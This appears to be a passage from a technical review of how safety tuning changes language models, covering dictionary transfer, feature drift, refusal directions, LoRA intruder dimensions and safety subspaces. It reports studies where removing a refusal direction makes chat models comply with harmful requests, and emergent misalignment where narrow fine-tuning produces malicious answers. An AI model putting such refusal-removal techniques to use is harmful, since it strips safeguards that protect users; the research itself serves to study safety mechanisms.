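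These figures leave out activations of unusual length, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and at the token that marks the start of a text. With them included, the explained share in Mistral fell from 61% to 32%. And in the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary did far worse than guessing the average activation. The chat version of that model had moved unusually far from its base, judging by the weights.

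Kissane and colleagues then continued training the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with the 800 million used to train a new dictionary. This raised the explained share to 65%, with unusual activations included. The dictionary therefore needed only a small correction, although they did not establish which entries changed. They took the results as a sign that the two models' residual streams are often extremely similar.

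### Six pairs of models at three depths

Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale and disagreed with that explanation. They used two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and took layers at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each base dictionary was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

Switching from web text to chats, with the base model still producing the activations, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3, for a total of 7 to 8. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. The gap to a dictionary trained on the chat model was about 9 points.

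The 9-point gap combines the effects of fine-tuning and of different dictionary training data, because only the chat dictionaries were trained on chats. Training a dictionary on the base model's activations for chats would have separated the two effects. The chat dictionaries also had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might have been wider with equal amounts.

A dictionary that loses only 2 points of explained variance could still miss a lot of what tuning added. Suppose tuning adds a direction that appears on 1% of tokens and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. That direction accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variance overall, so a dictionary that missed it completely would lose about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

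Galichin and colleagues next asked whether the dictionary works only because the activations hardly change. They ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth, which is too many for similarity to be the whole story. On these tokens they computed two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

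The explained ratio (ER) is the dictionary's error on the chat activation divided by the distance between the two models' activations, with both averaged over tokens. An ER below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is, on average, closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio (IR) is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either.

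The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Each code has 100 active features, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them on a typical token. Galichin and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence of feature drift, the reuse of old features in new contexts.

The explained ratio shows that the dictionary captures something specific to the chat model, but it is a weak test for the absence of new directions. Suppose the change at some token has two perpendicular parts, one along an old direction with squared length 6 and one along a new direction with squared length 4. A dictionary that reconstructs everything except the new part scores 4/10 = 0.4, well within the reported range. Some of the error is surely the ordinary error that the dictionary makes on any activation, and measuring that error on the base activations for the same tokens would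 show how much.

Low overlap is similarly ambiguous. Each code has exactly 100 active features, so if the dictionary reconstructs a new direction from ten old features, those ten will displace ten others. The overlap falls just as it would if tuning had merely activated ten old concepts.

The same measure can also look reassuring when averaged over all text, because rare topics have little effect on the average. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on maths and code, 94% to 97% of the 1,000 features most often active in Qwen3 1.7B were still among the top 1,000. These common features are presumably the least likely to concern something as rare as a request for a weapon.

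### How much a good reconstruction proves

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries can rebuild activations fairly well even if its entries mean nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with directions fixed at random values, so training could improve only the rule for activating them. With about 160 active features, an ordinary dictionary explained 85% of the variance and the random one explained 58%. When they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher, the dictionary explained 79%.

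A dictionary tied closely to random directions lost 6 points, slightly less than base dictionaries lose on chat models. The comparison is a little unfair, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each entry turn up to 37 degrees from its random direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. But a loss of this size evidently can't establish that a base dictionary's entries are the directions the chat model uses.

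The same was true in artificial data, where the true features are known. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. *Feature Drift* uses the fourth type, TopK, which recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so they are likely to miss rarely used directions.

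If the base model's dictionary fits the tuned model worse, that doesn't prove fine-tuning added something new. Borobia and colleagues applied Google's public dictionary for Gemma 2 to pruned copies of the model. Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights raised the unexplained variance from 27% to 37%, while a more careful pruning method raised it to 28%. Pruning doesn't teach a model anything, so the extra error in the pruned copies must come from distortion.

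The Qwen results in *Feature Drift* need separate treatment, because the base dictionaries lost almost nothing on the Qwen chat models. Galichin and colleagues put this down to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give grounds for another explanation. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, and a single direction then carries nearly all the variance. If that direction's share is $w$ and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

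$$\text{unexplained share overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained share outside that direction}$$

Their dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Galichin and colleagues left out start-of-text tokens, which solves the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction's share of the variance drops from 97% to 3% without the first token. In Qwen2.5 7B, its share stays at 99.7%, so a loss of 9 points outside the dominant direction would lower the overall figure by only about 0.03 points. Qwen's chat tuning may really have changed little, but a large change outside the dominant direction could produce nearly the same published figure. It would be easy to repeat the measurement with that direction removed.

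How well a base dictionary transfers also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested transfer in Dream 7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps instead of from left to right. At five layers from shallow to fairly deep, dictionaries from the base and instruction-tuned versions worked almost equally well in the tuned model. At the deepest layer, the base dictionary damaged the tuned model's predictions much more than the tuned dictionary did, especially on the model's own answers to instructions. The paper suggests that the base dictionary lacks directions that matter for following instructions. *Feature Drift* looked no deeper than about three quarters of the way up, so it would have missed an effect confined to the last layer.

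### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues also tested the idea on refusal, at layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they then approximated the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible with a nonnegative weighted sum of the top $k$ features' directions.

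| Features used | Cosine, chosen from chat activations | Cosine, chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 features appear in both lists. That is far more than the 0.06 expected by chance, but it still suggests that harmful prompts activate largely different features in the two models. Part of the difference may come from formatting, because the chat activations came from the last token of the chat template and the base activations from a plain line break after the instruction. A feature ranked 65th for one model also counts as missing from that model's list, so a small overlap doesn't show that the chat model's features were inactive in the base model.

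A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features recover 0.51² = 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. That is a good result compared with 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, which recover 64/2,304, or about 3%, of the squared length on average. The cosine for random directions is about 0.17, or about 0.12 if negative weights are forbidden.

However, the selection was far from random. Write $\Delta_j$ for how much more active feature $j$ is, on average, on the harmful prompts, and $d_j$ for its direction. For the chat model's activations,

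$$r = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction before scaling and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the dictionary's average errors on harmful and harmless prompts. This equation holds for any dictionary, good or bad. Choosing the features with the largest $\Delta_j$ therefore tends to favour features that point along $r$, even if they have nothing to do with refusal. In the extreme case, someone who searched 65,536 random directions for the 64 closest to $r$ could combine them to reach a cosine of about 0.50.

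The real chance level is between 0.12 and 0.50, because the procedure ranked features by their activity, not their closeness to $r$. Running the whole procedure with one of the random dictionaries from *Sanity Checks* would measure it. The features chosen from base activations don't serve as this control, because their ranking reflects the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which may point in a different direction.

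Some of the missing 74% may belong to features below the top 64, and some to features the method excludes because they are less active on harmful prompts. Only the equation's $\varepsilon$ term would indicate something that the dictionary can't express, and Galichin and colleagues don't report its size. Even a tiny $\varepsilon$ wouldn't rule out a new direction, since enough old entries can add up to any direction. The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on the same pair of models did list over a hundred chat-only features.

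The causal evidence is stronger than the geometric evidence. When Galichin and colleagues removed the direction rebuilt from the 64 chat-chosen features, the share of harmful requests that the chat model handled safely fell from 100% to about 10%, the same as when they removed the true refusal direction. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

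This effect is larger than expected, because removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 removes only about a quarter of the component along the true direction. If that is enough to produce the full effect, the later layers probably respond mostly to the part that these old features supply, and the remaining 74% may matter little for refusal.

The direction rebuilt from the base-chosen features had a much weaker effect. The share of safe responses fell only to about 70%, and adding the direction almost never caused a refusal. Galichin and colleagues see this asymmetry as confirmation of feature drift. It could also reflect a poorer fit. The chat-chosen features controlled refusal only when there were 32 or more of them, with a cosine of at least 0.44, while the cosine for the base-chosen features never exceeded 0.34. Comparing the two at equal cosines would be fairer.

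On balance, the experiment supports reuse. Refusal in this model depends heavily on directions already in the base model's dictionary. After tuning, these directions are active on harmful prompts in a way that most of them apparently weren't before. The experiment doesn't establish whether tuning also added anything.

### Small changes in activations, large changes in codes

Chopra's comparison of fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B also relied on a frozen dictionary. Google had trained it on the instruction-tuned release that Chopra started from, so any refusal feature that Google's own safety tuning created would count as old. These are the similarities between the starting model and each copy after 2,000 examples:

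| Fine-tuning data | Raw activations, layers 7 / 13 / 22 | Codes, layers 7 / 13 / 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |

Chopra interprets the gap between the columns as change that is hidden in the raw activations. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose the activation for some prompt is (7, 1, 0) before tuning and (7, 0, 1) after it. The cosine is 49/50 = 0.98, even though everything outside the first coordinate has changed. If the first coordinate is 7 on every prompt, a dictionary will store it in its offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and subtract it before computing the code. The codes are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

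So a raw cosine of 0.98 is poor evidence that little has changed, particularly in models with a dominant direction. The fall in the code cosine, though, involves only features already in the base model's dictionary.

Codes can also exaggerate a change. The dictionary Chopra used sets a feature to zero whenever it falls below a learned threshold, so a small drop across the threshold removes the feature from the code. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding a few randomly chosen feature directions to an activation can make a dictionary lose active features. In some layers the losses were as large as those from real changes to the prompt, though this didn't hold consistently across layers and models. A useful control would be to shift the original activations in random directions, by the same distance as fine-tuning moved them, and measure how much the codes change.

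Most of the drift came early. At layer 22, the code similarity in the safety run was already 0.762 after 400 examples, so the first fifth of the training produced about four fifths of the drop. A single cosine can't show whether many features moved slightly or a few moved a lot. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) looked at individual features in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after fine-tuning on maths, and found that most of the shift was in a small subset of them.

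Chopra claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects features in the early layers. To find the affected features, Chopra broke the activation change into its main directions, shifted the original activations along each one, and counted how many features switched on or off. Directions that switched unusually many features were treated as outliers. Safety training affected 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3. No other task had a ratio above 1.

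The ratio is very weak evidence for the claim, because the method lists exactly ten features for each outlier direction. Layer 7 had three outlier directions and layer 22 had one, so the claim depends on two extra directions. The claim is also inconsistent with the table. In the safety run, the codes changed much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, and the change at layer 7 was no larger than in the maths run. An automated judge classed only two of the 30 features at layer 7 as related to safety, and none at layer 22.

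### Personas and backtracking

The clearest case of tuning that strengthens an existing feature is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code, or on bad advice in one field, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a 2.1-million-feature dictionary trained on text from the model's pretraining data.

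They applied the dictionary to GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the models with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features responds, in ordinary documents, to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The rise in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model's answers did not yet show misalignment. Several of the other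 nine features respond to sarcasm or satire.

This result is more convincing than the refusal result in Gemma because one feature has a large effect by itself, it is active on recognisable text, and the original model already responds to it. The effect doesn't require a new direction or a new mechanism for reading one. Strengthening a character the model could already represent was apparently easier than learning bad car-repair advice as a separate skill.

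It is less clear how far the result carries over to safety tuning. The original GPT-4o had already been through post-training, and the harmful fine-tunes were short, with about 6,000 examples each. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar for this reason, and they say longer fine-tuning might need crosscoders. Because their dictionary was frozen, a new direction could not have appeared in their ranking.

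Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B that causes backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. This finding often appears next to the result above as another example of amplification, including in *Feature Drift*, but it doesn't show that the direction became more active. Ward and colleagues did check that the effect was specific. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", and it worked much better than adding the average activation or vectors taken from other steps of reasoning. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but by much less.

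A frozen dictionary would miss a pure "new readers" change, because the reconstruction error, the codes and the overlap between active features can all stay the same.

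## Comparing the weights before and after tuning

Unlike dictionaries and groupings, the weights do not depend on the text that researchers run through the models. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives everything that tuning changed, including changes that matter only on rare prompts. The result is billions of small numbers, so the usual first step is to break each weight matrix into simpler parts.

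### Singular vectors and intruders

Singular value decomposition (SVD), which Jain and colleagues used in their study of safety updates, writes a weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The matrix maps an input's component along $v_i$ to an output along $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The terms run from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first ones contribute most to the matrix.

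If tuning doubled one singular value and changed nothing else, that would be reweighting, because the matrix would produce the same output direction for the same input direction, only more strongly. An output direction unlike any the matrix had before tuning may be something new.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, turned this into a test:

1. Decompose the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
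2. Take the ten leading output directions of the tuned matrix.
3. For each one, find its largest cosine, ignoring sign, with any output direction of the pretrained matrix.
4. If that cosine is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, count the direction as an intruder dimension.

This is the best-match rule used for dictionary features, but the results don't vary with the random seed, because a matrix has only one singular value decomposition, apart from the signs of the singular vectors and the choice of vectors when singular values are equal.

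The test gave very different results for two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W + \gamma BA, \qquad \gamma = \alpha/r$$

Here $r$ is the rank, the largest number of independent directions the update can have, and $\alpha$ is a scaling setting. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 adjusts about 131,000.

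Shuttleworth and colleagues examined Llama-2 7B after training on code or maths, the original LLaMA 7B after instruction tuning, and the smaller, older RoBERTa after training on six classification tasks. LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2 at ranks up to 256 and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. At rank 2,048, the maths version of Llama-2 had none. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten leading directions, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. The contrast with LoRA was weaker beyond those ten. In Llama-2 trained on code, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders across the whole matrix.

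Intruders also cause forgetting, measured as worse prediction of text like that used in pretraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues showed this by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In the maths version of Llama-2 with rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%, but at rank 16 the same cut lowered maths accuracy by 15%. In RoBERTa, weakening a neighbouring pretrained direction made forgetting worse.

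None of these models was fine-tuned specifically to refuse. The results still matter for anyone who trains a safety-tuned copy with LoRA, because intruder dimensions in that copy may come from the training method and may have more to do with what the model forgot than with how it refuses.

### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive the strength at which a LoRA update should produce an intruder. They multiply the trained update by a factor $s$, so that $s = 1$ is the update as trained, and predict that the first intruder appears at

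$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

The denominator is the largest singular value of the trained update. The numerator $\bar\theta$ is a threshold that depends only on the pretrained matrix's singular values:

$$\bar\theta = D(z_0)^{-1/2}, \qquad D(z) = \varphi(z)\Big[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\Big], \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

Here $p$ is the number of singular values, $c$ is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and $z_0$ is a point just above the largest singular value. The derivation assumes that the update has no special relation to the old singular vectors.

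For a worked case, take a large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2. Since $c = 1$, the threshold simplifies to $1/\varphi(z_0)$. For this kind of matrix $\varphi$ approaches 1 at the top of the spectrum, so $\bar\theta$ is about 1. (Evaluating it 1% above the top gives 1.15.) Suppose we use the common setting $\alpha = 2r$, so $\gamma = 2$, and training gives $BA$ a largest singular value of 0.25. Then

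$$s^* = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.25} = 2$$

The trained update would have to be twice as strong to produce an intruder. If a higher learning rate had raised the largest singular value of $BA$ to 0.625, the update's strength would be 1.25 and $s^*$ would be 0.8, so the trained model would already have an intruder. The intruder's singular value would be $1.25 + 1/1.25 = 2.05$, just above the old maximum.

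If an update of the same total size is spread evenly over 400 directions, roughly as in full fine-tuning, each direction has a strength of $1.25/\sqrt{400} = 0.06$, far below the threshold. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest new direction typically had a strength less than 1% of the threshold.

The formula was tested on 18 LoRA adapters (trained updates) for seven base models. Its prediction was within a factor of two of the measured strength for 82% of layers, slightly below the 83% achieved by giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold. The formula is more useful for telling layers apart before any thresholds have been measured. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. Real intruders tended to appear at somewhat lower strengths than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2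 to 1.5.

The number of intruders depends heavily on the base model and the training settings. Rank-256 LoRA training on maths, with the same recipe for both models, put intruders in 91% of the adapted matrices of Mistral 7B and in none of those of OLMo 2 7B. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral, the share fell to 27%, while accuracy on maths problems rose from 65% to 69%. A model can evidently learn the same skill with many intruders or with few, so a count from a safety-tuned model would mean little without a harmless fine-tune with the same settings for comparison.

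They also built artificial updates to separate strength from novelty. A strong update aligned with the leading old directions never produced an intruder. When they aligned it with weaker old directions, a new large singular value appeared, but its direction still matched an old one. In both cases the test correctly treated the change as stronger use of existing directions.

### A new direction or a new mixture

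A direction can have a low cosine with every old singular vector and still lie in the space those vectors span. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to the cosine test because it can indicate a change when the network's behaviour is the same. Reordering the hidden units causes this error, but reordering the singular vectors doesn't, because the test compares each new vector with all the old ones.

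In their example, a layer has the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the weight matrix's two rows, and the next layer's columns to match, doesn't change the function the network computes. But the largest cosine between an old output direction and a new one is 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.8, both new directions would count as intruders.

Fine-tuning doesn't normally shuffle neurons, so this case is unlikely to explain intruders in practice. Mixing is a more realistic concern. Suppose 16 of a matrix's singular values are nearly equal. A small update can replace their 16 output directions with combinations of those directions. An equal mixture of all 16 has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with each, so it counts as an intruder even though the matrix could already produce that direction.

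Shuttleworth and colleagues acknowledge the general point. In $n$ dimensions, a vector's largest cosine with a complete set of perpendicular directions can be as low as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If a square pretrained matrix has no zero singular values, every intruder is a mixture of the matrix's old output directions.

Mixing is hard to rule out mathematically. Xie and Alanwar checked whether a standard theorem could guarantee that the leading directions had hardly rotated, but the gaps between singular values were too small for the theorem to apply to any of the 9,840 matrices. In practice, full fine-tuning still leaves the leading directions closely matched, so mixing isn't inevitable.

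Wang and colleagues propose comparing each new direction with a subspace instead of with single vectors. They keep enough leading output directions of the pretrained matrix to cover a chosen share of its squared singular values, and call their span $S_0$. A unit vector $u$ in the tuned matrix's output space is an intruder if

$$\lVert P_{S_0} u \rVert^2 < \varepsilon$$

where $P_{S_0}$ projects onto $S_0$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small cut-off. If $S_0$ contains the 16 directions in the example, their mixture has a projection of 1 and no longer counts. The definition resembles the test by Jain and colleagues, who measured how far safety updates lay outside the old matrix's outputs.

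This definition can also make the opposite error and count a new direction as old, because a large subspace captures much of any direction. The subspace test for leftover dictionary features has the same problem. In the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the subspace needed about two thirds of the directions to cover 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Most of a random update would lie inside a subspace that large, so their finding that most of a LoRA update lies inside the old subspace is weak evidence of reuse.

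A training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence of how much reweighting can achieve. They froze each adapted matrix and learned one scaling factor for each coordinate of its input, rather than a separate update. With this rescaling and a newly trained output layer, RoBERTa averaged 85.2 on six language-understanding tasks, the same as full fine-tuning and slightly below LoRA's 86.7. However, those tasks are much narrower than learning when to refuse.

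### Looking for a safety subspace

If safety tuning added a separate part to the model, its weight changes might occupy a subspace that other training leaves mostly unchanged. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They built candidate subspaces from two kinds of weight difference, one between a base model and its released chat version, and the other between a base model and a copy they had fine-tuned on safe answers only. They decomposed each difference with SVD and took the span of its leading output directions.

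The team then fine-tuned the chat models further, either on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have preserved much of the harmful update's effect and little of the maths update's. For comparison, they used random subspaces of the same size.

The table shows the share of each fine-tune's effect that remained when the subspace contained a quarter of the available directions. The shares are calculated from the published scores. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the maths effect is the gain in accuracy on school-level problems.

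| Chat model | Harmfulness: candidate / random | Maths: candidate / random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% / 19% | 43% / 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% / 20% | 35% / 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% / 4% | 27% / 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% / 12% | 0% / 14% |
| Llama-2 7B | 36% / 10% | 40% / 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions of alignment are powerful for learning in general and not specific to safety. Results from the two smallest models support this well, since the candidate subspace helped harmful training and maths training about equally. In the three larger models, its advantage over a random subspace was greater for harmful training. The maths gains in those models were only 7 to 11 percentage points in total, so the maths shares are rough, but safety could still be somewhat concentrated in the alignment directions.

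The reverse experiment gave a more clearly negative result. The team fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together, so the subspace couldn't be used to filter out the harm without also reducing maths accuracy.

They also compared the leading subspaces of different updates directly. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$, the overlap is

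$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

which is 1 when one subspace contains the other and 0 when they are perpendicular. The maths and harmful updates overlapped with each other more than the harmful update overlapped with alignment. That may partly reflect their history, because both were short fine-tunes of the same chat model with the same recipe. The copies trained only on safe answers allow a fairer comparison, and there the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one.

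However, tuning had made those copies only a little safer. The Llama-2 copy scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for its base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. Its weight change is therefore a poor guide to how successful safety tuning changes a model. Another run, using DPO on Llama 3.2 1B, gave the same pattern of overlaps.

The team ran maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and compared the leading subspaces of the activations. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the maths prompts. But a single refusal direction would barely change this measure. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share 99 directions and differ in one, their overlap is 0.99.

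The team accepts that single directions can control refusal in a given model. It argues against a stronger idea, which some defences rely on, that safety occupies a stable subspace one can protect or edit without affecting other abilities. The experiments are good evidence against that idea for subspaces built from weight changes. They don't settle whether tuning created any directions, because a new direction could lie in a region of weight space that maths training also changes.

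### Why a new singular vector is not a new activation direction

Tuning can add a new direction to the activations without adding an intruder to the weights. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 5 and 0 along three perpendicular output axes, so its output along the third axis is always zero. If tuning raises the third singular value to 0.1, inputs along the third input axis produce a small output along the third output axis. This output direction is new, but a complete decomposition of the original matrix already included that axis, with a singular value of zero. The axis therefore has a cosine of 1 with one of the original singular vectors, and the test finds no intruder.

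A matrix can write a direction that the base model never used even if tuning leaves its weights unchanged. If the matrix could always produce that output but never received the necessary input, a change in an earlier layer can supply that input.

An intruder is not sufficient either. Its output is $\sigma u(v \cdot x)$, which is zero whenever the input $x$ is perpendicular to $v$, so an intruder that responds only to inputs the model never receives will produce nothing. When it does respond, its output may be a mixture that the old matrix already produced, or a direction that other layers already wrote to the residual stream.

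A researcher who finds an intruder in a safety-tuned model can check both its input direction $v$ and its output direction $u$. Running harmful and harmless prompts through the tuned model shows whether $v \cdot x$ is larger on the harmful ones. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, $u$ needs to be compared, like any other candidate direction, with base-model dictionaries and with the base model's activations on varied text. Without these checks, finding an intruder shows only that the matrix changed.

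## Testing the refusal direction across the two models

Researchers can also test whether two models share a refusal direction by computing the harmful-minus-harmless difference in one model's activations, changing the other model's activations along it, and counting refusals. Adding the direction on harmless requests tests whether it can cause refusal, and removing it on harmful requests tests whether refusal depends on it. Both tests can be run with the base model's direction in the tuned model or the tuned model's direction in the base model.

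Backward transfer, which tests the tuned model's refusal direction in the base model, is more informative than forward transfer. If adding the direction makes the base model refuse, the base model's later layers already respond to it. If removing it stops refusals that the base model produces on its own, the base model was already using it. A failed forward transfer, where the base model's direction has no effect in the tuned model, is harder to interpret because a refusal direction is hard to estimate from a model that rarely refuses.

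### Base models that already refuse

Arditi and colleagues worked only with chat models. They tested 13 from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in every one a single direction controlled refusal in both tests. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Like most researchers at the time, they assumed that models learn to refuse during fine-tuning.

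In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, counting only replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding a refusal direction from either the base or chat version raised the refusal rate above 88%. Removing the direction stopped nearly all refusals.

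Both of those models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may have included chatbot refusals. The data may also have been unusual in other ways. Qwen's developers say they pretrained the next generation, Qwen2, partly on instruction data and on text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data.

LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often saying that it didn't understand or couldn't help, and removing the refusal direction had little effect on them. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Pythia 12B, also trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of requests, or all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. Base models evidently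 don't need chatbot transcripts to learn to refuse, but the transcripts may be why some of them refuse the way a chat model does.

More recent base models can refuse far more often. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3.5 27B refused all 313 harmful prompts in a standard test set, and that its replies were coherent. Comparing that model with its chat version would reveal little about where refusal came from.

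### Truthfulness transfers, refusal mostly doesn't

Du and colleagues ran the forward tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with truthfulness as a comparison. They computed a truthfulness direction in the base model, the supervised Tülu model and Meta's final release by taking the difference between average activations on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The three directions were very similar. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the base model's direction separated the final model's activations on true and false statements with 81% to 99% accuracy, compared with 82% to 99% for one built from the final model's own direction.

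They also used the directions to change the models' answers. Let $P$ be the probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of answering "FALSE", averaged over false statements, and let $\tilde P$ be the same quantity after adding the direction. The effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

which is 1 if the model becomes certain that the false statements are true. If $P$ rises from −0.9 to 0.81, for example, the effect is 1.71/1.9 = 0.9. A matching formula covers true statements. The base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 in the final model, never more than 0.04 away from those of the final model's own direction. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

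The result for refusal was different. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. The table gives the share of replies to harmless and harmful requests that opened with a refusal phrase, for the Llama models (100 requests of each kind) and two other model families.

| Model | Harmless, unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed |
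|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.01 | 0.59 | – | 0.21 | 0.17 | – |
| Llama supervised | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Llama final | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The results for the final Llama and Gemma models clearly support Du and colleagues' conclusion that the base model's refusal direction has limited use after tuning. The Qwen results do not, at least on harmful requests, where removing the base direction cut refusals from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction did.

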